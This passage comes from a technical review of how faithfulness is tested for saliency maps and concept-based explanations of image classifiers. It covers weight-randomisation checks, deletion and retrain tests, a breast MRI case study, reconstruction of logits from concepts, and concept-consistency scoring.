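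Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance is not negative, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. A procedure that ignored the network and drew a new map of random noise each time would therefore get the best possible score. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are statistically much like noise, so they have an advantage in any ranking based on these measures.

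However, this is no reason to dismiss the plain gradient's pass. Computing the gradient twice for the same network and photograph gives the same map, so any change after randomisation must come from the weights. A method that produced new noise each time would give different maps even for an unchanged network, which a researcher could detect by running it twice. The proof does undermine the inference that a method whose map changes more is more faithful.

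Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers. They replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Ranking the methods by structural similarity after randomisation gave roughly the opposite order.

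They take this as a reason to doubt the randomisation ranking, although they acknowledge that occlusion is also flawed because it produces unusual images. The conflict may be less serious than it seems. Guided backpropagation marks edges, and blurring an object's edges removes much of the evidence for its class, so an edge detector might do well in the same test without using the network. A method can therefore find pixels that matter to the classifier and still reveal little about what this particular classifier learned.

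### When part of the trained network remains

The cascade starts at the logits and moves down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trained lower layers and $g$ for the randomised upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near 0 both before and after randomisation.

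They illustrated this by drawing relevance maps for a VGG-16 after randomising everything above layer 12 with five sets of random weights. The surface of a lake, skin and grass had low scores before and after randomisation. The outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick remained visible. A map of the summed activations at layer 12 already had much the same pattern, which suggests that the trained lower layers produced it.

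A network with skip connections preserves even more. A skip connection copies a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output, so information still gets through when the layer itself is random. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network by a sum,

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x),$$

in which only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta$. Suppose $B$ supplies 8 points of the school bus logit, while $A$ supplied 2 before randomisation and supplies −1 after it. The logit falls from 10 to 7, and most of a faithful map should stay the same.

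Randomising a late layer of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class logits clearly correlated with their original values in the three photographs examined, and the relevance maps barely changed. The part of the relevance that passed through the skip connection stayed almost the same, while the smaller part that passed through the random weights changed greatly. This is a good objection to expecting a completely different map after randomising a single layer. It is a weaker objection to the cascade, where the first step already replaces the weights that compute the logits.

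Their last argument concerns large activations, and it also applies to networks without skip connections. Take a unit with random, normally distributed weights centred on 0. Some of its inputs are large and others small, with every large input at least $K$ times every small one. The two groups contain $n_L$ and $n_S$ inputs. Each group's weighted sum is normally distributed, and the ratio of two such sums follows a Cauchy distribution. If the large inputs have a positive sum, the probability that the sum of the small inputs is at least as high is no more than

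$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

The table shows this limit for several cases.

| | Equal numbers | 4 times as many small inputs | 25 times as many small inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large inputs at least 2 times larger | 14.8% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| At least 5 times larger | 6.3% | 12.1% | 25.0% |
| At least 10 times larger | 3.2% | 6.3% | 14.8% |

So if a trained lower layer responds strongly to the wheels and weakly to the sky, the wheels will probably still dominate after the layers above become random. The theorem covers one unit, but Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained classifiers and found them low. The effect weakens if small activations greatly outnumber large ones.

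However, the random weights determine the sign of each group's sum, so the wheels may keep a large score, but it is as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem therefore explains why absolute maps stay similar, but gives much less reason to expect this of signed maps. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worst for absolute scores.

No trained layer remains at the last step of the cascade, so a failure there needs another explanation. The argument about large activations still partly applies, because bright pixels are large inputs to the first layer. But guided backpropagation also failed when all the weights were random, and its tendency to reconstruct the image is enough to explain that.

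### Images with two objects

If an image shows only a digit on a black background, a trained network's saliency map should probably highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too because the image contains nothing else. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Yona and Greenfeld, argues that similar maps for such an image reveal little about the saliency method. The same may be true of ImageNet photographs with one large object in the centre.

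Yona and Greenfeld treat this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses, so it can hide the effect of training on the map. They therefore compare the maps over several tasks to which the same image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

$S(x; M_t)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. If the difference between the two maps is clearly nonzero for some tasks, the method depends on the weights.

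In one task, a network learned to distinguish complete digits from an equal number with the bottom half removed. Its guided backpropagation map of a complete digit differed clearly from that of a random network. In another task, each image showed a digit with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network learned to classify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object the network had learned to classify.

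They also trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair came from the classes the network had to name, and it reached about 77% accuracy. For this network, both methods highlighted the espresso and left the baboon dark. For a random network, and for one that had not trained on these pairs, the methods highlighted both photographs.

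This evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It does not show that the method can separate two classes in one image, because the baboon was never a possible answer and the network could learn to suppress it in every case. Nie and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing maps for two classes, and found that the guided maps were nearly the same.

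A user with only one task also gains little from a method's success on pairs of photographs if the method's maps for that task hardly change when the weights are random. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's practical conclusion that methods should be compared on particular tasks instead of being ruled out for every use.

### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified versions of the weight test. To reduce noise in the maps, the smooth version averages each one over 50 copies of the photograph with added noise, for both the trained and the randomised network, and then measures the structural similarity between the two averaged maps. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that the lower layers do not keep their trained weights until the end of the test.

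Averaging made gradient-based methods' maps after randomisation much more similar to their maps before it, as Binder and colleagues' proof would suggest, but barely changed the results for guided backpropagation and for relevance propagation with only positive shares. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging can remove accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also point out that noisiness may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it before the test could make the results unrepresentative of the maps users will see.

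In both networks, randomising only the top or only the bottom layer reduced accuracy to chance. But the maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed faster when randomisation started at the bottom. This supports the argument that trained lower layers keep the maps similar in the usual cascade.

The efficient version of the test does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. With $p_b$ for the share of pixels in bin $b$,

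$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b, \qquad q = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}.$$

If 90% of a map's pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, $H$ is 0.33. If randomising the network splits the pixels evenly between the two bins, $H$ rises to 0.69 and $q$ is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex in this sense, because a fully random network has no clear pattern to explain.

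This avoids the bias towards noise in pairwise comparisons, but entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If a map's high scores all moved from the bus to the road, its entropy could stay the same, and $q$ would then be 0 even though the explanation had changed completely. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a map does not depend on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on photographs, digits and clothing, and none was consistently best. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. They also included random maps, which should rank last. These ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of relevance propagation ranked below them by small margins.

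Each test was scored from 0 to 1 on whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, the average scores were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The original was never the best of the three, but the improvements were modest and many were within the variation between runs.

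Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues report that all their tested methods pass by this standard, since every map changed to some degree. This weak test excludes an edge detector, which never uses the weights, but accepts a method whose map changes too little for anyone to see. A more useful test would require the trained network's map to differ from random networks' maps by more than those random maps differ from each other, as in Lucatelli and colleagues' comparison. Even then, a pass would show only that training affected the map, not that the method divides credit well among the pixels.

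### Exact sums with random weights

No randomisation test of B-cos or FaCT maps appears to have been published. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite the work of Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to doubt post-hoc maps, and base the case for their own maps on the exact sums.

The closest evidence comes from CoDA-Nets, an earlier design by the inventors of B-cos networks. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) explains that each unit computes its weights from its input, so the whole network reduces to a matrix times the image and the pixel contributions add up to the logit. B-cos networks share this property, and both designs encode each pixel as six numbers. In *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021), Böhle, Fritz and Schiele reset the layers to random values one at a time, starting at the output. They found that the contribution maps changed markedly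 with every layer, and concluded that the maps pass the randomisation test.

The CoDA-Net maps show positive and negative contributions in different colours, which avoids the problem with absolute values. But the paper gives only example maps as evidence, with no correlations and no comparison between random networks. It also includes gradient times input maps for ordinary ResNets, which were noisy and revealed little of relevance. Those maps might well change even more under randomisation, so the CoDA-Net result does not show that exact sums do better in this test.

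In B-cos maps, the six-number encoding should remove most of the similarity caused by multiplying by pixel values. If two networks produced independent random weights of similar size everywhere for a photograph that is half mid-grey and half black or white, a black or white pixel would have a larger absolute contribution than a grey one only 61% of the time. The absolute rank correlation between the two maps would be about 0.04, compared with the 0.42 that integrated gradients gave for the non-black pixels of a digit.

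The weights are a more likely source of outlines, because in a B-cos network they depend on the photograph. Each layer multiplies its weights by a power of the cosine between a filter and a patch of the image. This cosine stays the same across an evenly coloured area and changes at a boundary, even if the filter is random. A random B-cos network could therefore mark the outline of a bus. The colourful B-cos images, which display the weights instead of the contributions, would need a separate test for the same reason.

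Large activations may also explain a result from HiT, the transformer that adds up patches. When Jeanneret and colleagues randomised it, the absolute correlations fell at the first step and then levelled off. With a random linear classifier, the typical size of a patch's contribution is proportional to the length of the patch's vector. Patches with long vectors therefore tend to keep large absolute scores, though their signs become arbitrary. Signed correlations would show whether anything beyond the effect of vector length remained.

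The usual cascading randomisation test would give a misleading result for FaCT. The layers that turn concepts into logits don't affect a concept's activation, so randomising them would correctly leave the wheel concept's heatmap unchanged, with a correlation of 1. Only the map of the wheel concept's contribution to the school bus logit should change.

The comparison would become meaningless once the cascade reached the encoder, because a random encoder row no longer defines a wheel concept. A better test would keep the dictionary and randomise the layers before it, starting with the one nearest the pixels. The concept might then stay off in many photographs, giving blank maps for which rank correlation is undefined. A researcher would have to report how often this happened and compare the remaining signed maps with those from several random networks.

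## Deletion and reconstruction as tests of faithfulness

Randomisation tests can show whether a map depends on what the network learned, but not whether the highlighted pixels mattered more to the prediction than the others. Researchers usually check this by removing those pixels and running the network again. For concept-based explanations, they can also check whether the explanation contains enough information to reconstruct the network's output.

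### Removing pixels

The deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018), ranks the pixels of a photograph by their scores in a saliency map and replaces the highest-scored ones with a constant colour. It runs the network on the altered photograph and records the probability of the label the network chose for the original. It repeats this with the next batch of pixels until no original pixels remain, then plots the probability against the share of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the map's score, and a smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early.

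Suppose a classifier gives "school bus" a probability of 0.9. With one map, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the program removes a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the pixels, so the area under the curve is 0.21. With another map, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the area is 0.51. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

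Unlike localisation scores, neither test needs annotations or penalises a map for correctly highlighting the background.

The replacement for a removed pixel is harder to justify. Petsiuk and colleagues found that restoring an oval region on a plain background could make a classifier predict "balloon", so for insertion they started from a blurred image. For deletion they kept the constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. But when a grey patch lowers the probability of "school bus", the curve doesn't show whether it fell because the patch hides a wheel or because the network was never trained on buses with grey patches.

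*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to the network. An ImageNet classifier labelled 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to label the photographs therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

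### Retraining and filling in

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that use the squares or the variance of gradients across noisy copies of an image did much better.

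However, the retrained network is different from the one that the map explains. If the wheels are missing from every photograph, the new network can learn to use the windows, so ROAR partly measures where the images contain information about the class. The removed area can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and when those pixels are removed, the position of the hole still reveals the answer. Their test, ROAD, estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the results, and skipping it saved up to 99% of the computation.

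Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both tests still favour blurry maps. They blurred existing saliency maps without using the network or the photographs, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%. A coarse map such as Grad-CAM's may therefore score better than a detailed one for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

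### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how such design choices affect the conclusions about a medical classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026). They trained a transformer to sort MRI scans of one breast into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", using 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly and was best at distinguishing malignant cases.

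They compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the attention weights, from the final layer or combined over all layers, and give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with the gradient of a class score. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies activations by gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

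The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. Black replacement and white replacement used values far outside the range in the scans. Minimum-intensity replacement used the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking prevented the transformer from using the patch without changing the image. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for single-class maps, averaged over the three classes; lower is better.

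| Method | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and the 95% confidence intervals of all six rows overlapped. With attention masking, the best method's lead over a random order was 0.176. A researcher who tried only black patches could have concluded that none of these maps was useful.

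Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods also changed. The evidence for this is weaker, at least at the top of the ranking, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the two best in every column and the differences between them were well within the uncertainty.

They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is sound for a transformer, which can run with some patches missing. But a larger separation does not by itself make the ranking more accurate, and the network had still not trained on scans with most patches missing.

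Using attention masking, they then made the comparison fairer to methods that give one map for all classes. For each class-specific method, they averaged the three classes' maps, using absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence for another.

| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
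| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

(The paper reports 0.412 for GMAR in one comparison and 0.445 in the other, without explaining the difference.)

After averaging, Grad-CAM fell from joint first to last, though it still did better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being given the class to explain. They don't claim that their averaging is the best possible, and the absolute gradients may have harmed the map in other ways.

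The ranking of methods also depended on smaller choices in the test. Grad-CAM scored best on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead when only the first 30% of deletions counted. The two methods' maps looked clearly different for scans without a lesion even though their scores were almost the same, so a good score did not identify one correct map.

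### Removing concepts from FaCT

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used deletion to test FaCT's concept contributions. Using 8 photographs from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they removed concepts in order of importance and recorded the fall in the highest logit and in overall accuracy. They compared rankings of the same concepts by FaCT's contributions, by saliency (the gradient of the logit with respect to the concept's response) and by Sobol indices.

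A Sobol index measures importance by variance. The method in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) randomly weakens parts of the input many times and calculates how much each part is responsible for the variation in the output. For a concept $k$ and a logit $L$, the index is

$$S_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid \text{all concepts except } k)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}.$$

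The numerator holds the other concepts fixed, varies only $k$, and averages the resulting variance over many settings of the others.

Removing concepts in the order of their contributions produced the steepest falls for both a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, with the widest gap at the earlier removals. The results are given as curves without summary figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. FaCT could have failed this test, because the exact sum did not guarantee a good ranking. Removing a concept can change a logit by much more or less than its contribution, as in the earlier example with two concepts.

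The competing rankings could have been stronger. A gradient can be large for a concept that is inactive in the photograph, even though removing that concept changes nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the concept's response would have avoided this problem.

The Sobol indices were estimated from only 4 designs, or sets of random settings for the concepts. According to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, CRAFT uses 32 designs for the few concepts of each class. FaCT's dictionaries have thousands of concepts, so even 4 designs required more than 32,000 forward passes per photograph, and 32 would have required more than 250,000. Estimates from 4 designs are probably very noisy, so the result is better evidence that Sobol indices are impractical for large dictionaries than that they measure importance badly. The standard index also has no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers a logit can rank near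 the top, although removing it raises the logit.

Removing just a few concepts in order of contribution made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to the always-active concepts. They see the collapse as a sign that the contributions are faithful, since removing these concepts did the most damage.

But this part of the test has much the same weakness as grey patches. Most concepts are inactive in any given photograph, so the later layers can still work when a wheel concept is absent. If the always-active concepts supply the average activation vector, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect, removing them produces a feature map unlike that of any photograph, and this unfamiliar input could partly explain the collapse.

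Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the early cuts but kept these concepts in place. The sharp drop disappeared, but the contributions still gave steeper falls than saliency and Sobol indices in both networks. This is the stronger result because it shows that the contributions also gave a better ranking of concepts that vary between photographs.

### Rebuilding all the logits

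In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) reject deletion as a test of concepts. They argue that nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting others, and that a network may behave unpredictably on the altered activations. They also cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature. An evaluation based on such inputs could fail to show what the model does with real ones.

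Their alternative, called SURF, tests whether a simple formula can rebuild the network's logits from the explanation. The formula multiplies each concept's response by its importance and adds up the products:

$$\hat L_c = \sum_k \alpha_{ck}\, u_{ck}.$$

Here $u_{ck}$ is the response of concept $k$ in the explanation of class $c$, and $\alpha_{ck}$ is its importance, which stays the same for every photograph. Kumar and Ahuja insist on a simple formula because it represents the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If the formula were complicated, the reader would have to do most of the work of deriving the prediction.

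SURF measures the average error in the logits and also converts them into probabilities. If $p_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$ and $\hat p_c$ the rebuilt one, the probability error for a photograph is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - \hat p_c|.$$

For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the formula gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2. This is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes for the two to match.

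Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. A perfect explanation used the weights of a ResNet-50's own final layer as its concepts and importances. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts as well. They compared SURF with the older measures from the concept methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network on them, while ConceptSHAP's first trains a small network to do the rebuilding. The table gives the probability error.

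| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Neither of the older measures detected the random importances, because neither uses them. ConceptSHAP's measure gave the random explanation the best score, probably because the trained network had learned to recover the answer from random mixtures of the activations. SURF gave the expected results, but its zero error for the perfect explanation was guaranteed because its formula has the same form as the network's final layer.

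Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing each method five concepts per class. The results below are for a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned dictionary | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, with image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7% |
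| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Repeated matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions chosen to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, including the sparse autoencoder, whose explanation misplaced about a fifth of the probability. The autoencoder also wasn't the best method for every network. For one that predicts attributes of faces, MCD had a lower logit error and matched more of the attributes.

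CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as that of a random explanation, but its formula still picked the network's top class for 90.6% of the photographs, compared with 1.3% for the random one. The probability error may be largely due to the scale of the reconstructed logits. If a formula turned logits of 10, 2 and 1 into 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, it would preserve every ratio between them, but the probability of the top class would fall from over 99.9% to 35%. CRAFT's importances come from sensitivity analysis and are shares of variance, so they shouldn't be expected to reconstruct a logit when used as weights. SURF therefore shows that adding up CRAFT's numbers doesn't give the prediction, but it doesn't show that CRAFT ranks the concepts badly.

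Kumar and Ahuja offer a different reason for the large errors. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only photographs of that class, so the concepts for "piano" may describe an elephant photograph very poorly. SURF still uses them to calculate that photograph's piano logit. This matters more to someone who wants to know why the network preferred one label to another than to someone who only wants to see the evidence for the top label.

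The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently. The paper that introduced HU-MCD used deletion to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. Under SURF, HU-MCD was more faithful only with a small number of concepts, and MCD did better as the number grew.

SURF can so far assess explanations of just the final layer of a network, where the only remaining calculation is a weighted sum. FaCT was not among the seven methods.

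### Exact scores and measured effects

A test on a language model gives some idea of how well additive scores can predict the effects of interventions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They then divided each classifier's output among the features using SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features.

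Xie and Al-Moubayed next strengthened 116 features one at a time in GPT-2 and measured how much this changed its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The size of a feature's average SHAP score correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant.

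Averaging the scores over many reviews caused part of the problem with direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features from individual reviews, the scores computed for each review correlated with the direction of the effect at 0.14 and 0.09, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores tracked the size of the effect at least as well as the scores for each review did.

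They also edited sentences so that they would know the source of the change. After they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one about 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. After they deleted the only word expressing an opinion, it did so 52% of the time. FaCT's heatmaps similarly miss concepts that another part of the image has switched off.

The comparison is not entirely fair to SHAP, because the scores explained the added classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. A feature could affect one and not the other. FaCT avoids this mismatch because its contributions split up a logit of the same network in which the deletions are made. Still, agreement among attribution methods may not show that they are faithful. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural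 network, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects.

### Errors that each test can miss

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores. If FaCT reported ten times the true contribution for every concept, the deletion curve would stay the same. A reconstruction test would detect this error, because the contributions would no longer add up to the logit, but it can miss others. Suppose wheels, windows and paint contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 6. If an explanation swapped the values for wheels and paint, they would still add up to 6. A deletion test could detect this mistake, because it would remove the paint first, which might hardly lower the logit.

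SURF can also detect such a swap, because it uses the same importances for every photograph. Importances that happen to give the right total for a bus with large wheels will give the wrong total for a bus whose wheels are hidden. FaCT's weights change with the photograph, so if SURF's formula used them, its error for FaCT's own logits would be zero by design.

Kumar and Ahuja say that building an explanation into a model removes the need for faithfulness checks, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. Two reconstruction tests could still be informative for FaCT. One would compare the sum with the logits of the original B-cos network to measure what the dictionary lost. The other would replace the changing weights with their averages for each class to test how far an explanation of one school bus applies to another.

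Deletion measures the effect of an intervention, which the exact sum does not determine, so it is the more demanding test of FaCT. Researchers could make it more precise by comparing each contribution with the fall in the logit, instead of using only the contributions' order, and by setting always-active concepts to their usual level instead of zero. They would still need to report more than one measure. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which the saliency method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often ranked lowest by another.

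## Whether the traced concepts are consistent, understandable and learned

Both of FaCT's sums would stay exact even if random numbers replaced its dictionary. The classifier would get worse, but each concept's activation would still split exactly among the pixels. We therefore can't tell from the sums whether a concept responds to the same pattern in different photographs, whether people can recognize that pattern, or whether the concept reflects anything the network learned.

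The concept layer reduces accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report a loss of less than 3% compared with the B-cos network that each FaCT model starts from. This figure excludes any accuracy lost to the B-cos layers. Allowing more active concepts per photograph raises accuracy, and an early cut in the network needs more of them than a late one to reach the same accuracy. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, adding a dictionary after the third or fourth block of a B-cos ResNet-34 lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

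### A score for consistency

Earlier work tested concepts by comparing their heatmaps with outlines that annotators drew around parts of objects. This fails for concepts that nobody annotated. For example, FaCT has concepts for ships' masts, grass and helmets, which are missing from the annotations that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined.

Their alternative, the C²-score, replaces the annotators with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. DINOv2 tends to give similar vectors to matching parts of different objects. A second network, LoftUp, enlarges DINOv2's feature map until every pixel $i$ of an image $I$ has a vector $h_i(I)$. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues subtract the average vector over the dataset, because otherwise even unrelated pixels had somewhat similar vectors.

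Let $m_i(I)$ be the concept's heatmap, without negative values and rescaled to add up to 1. The first step averages the DINOv2 vectors, giving the most weight to the pixels that the heatmap highlights:

$$e_I = \sum_i m_i(I)\, h_i(I).$$

The second step compares these averages for every pair of different images. With $s_I$ for image $I$'s share of the concept's total activation,

$$\text{consistency} = \sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J).$$

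The consistency is high if a concept highlights wheels in every photograph, because the vectors $e_I$ then point in similar directions, and lower if it highlights wheels in some photographs and dogs' faces in others. The sum leaves out each image's comparison with itself, so a perfectly consistent concept that responds equally to ten images gets 0.9 instead of 1.

The last step averages the consistency over all concepts and subtracts the consistency of a "random concept", which has a random heatmap on every image. For each concept, the calculation uses the 5% of activating test images with the strongest responses, with a minimum of ten images if the concept has that many. It leaves out concepts that respond to fewer than five images.

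The table compares FaCT's concepts with single channels of the same B-cos networks.

| Network, block and dataset | Single channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, block 4, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, block 3, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, block 3, CUB | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, block 4, CUB | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those CRAFT and concept relevance propagation found in an ordinary version of the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show this comparison as distributions of scores.

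The C²-score depends on both the concept and its heatmap. CRAFT's heatmaps here were coarse grids enlarged to the size of the photograph, so even a good wheel concept would include some road and bodywork in the average and score lower. FaCT's lead could therefore come from better concepts, sharper maps or both. Rescoring FaCT's concepts with similarly coarse, enlarged maps would separate the two effects.

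The random baseline also favours FaCT over CRAFT. Photographs of one class resemble each other, so a random concept has a consistency of about 0.40 within a single class, but only 0.0005 over the whole dataset. CRAFT finds its concepts separately for each class, so its baseline is the within-class figure, and even a perfect CRAFT concept can score only about 0.6. A FaCT concept can score close to 1, and one that responds to only one class would score about 0.4 even with a random heatmap. Some FaCT concepts are this specific, such as one for ping-pong balls, though others, such as fur, respond to many classes. A fairer baseline would draw the random maps on the same photographs that activate each concept.

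The concepts from single channels and relevance propagation are also shared by all classes, so these methods do not have CRAFT's disadvantage. The large gap between FaCT's concepts and the channels is therefore better evidence, though a dictionary with more class-specific concepts could still reach a high score more easily. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 suits different kinds of concepts. A network that represents objects and their parts well may be poorly suited to measuring the consistency of a concept for curves.

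### What people could recognise

For their user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues randomly chose 100 early-layer and 100 late-layer concepts from FaCT models based on a DenseNet-121, along with 30 early and 30 late B-cos channels. Participants saw the ten images that activated each concept most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. Each FaCT concept came in two versions, with and without heatmaps, and no participant saw both. The researchers divided the resulting 460 questions among ten groups, and 38 volunteers completed the survey.

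The participants found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers, which fits the usual argument for dictionaries.

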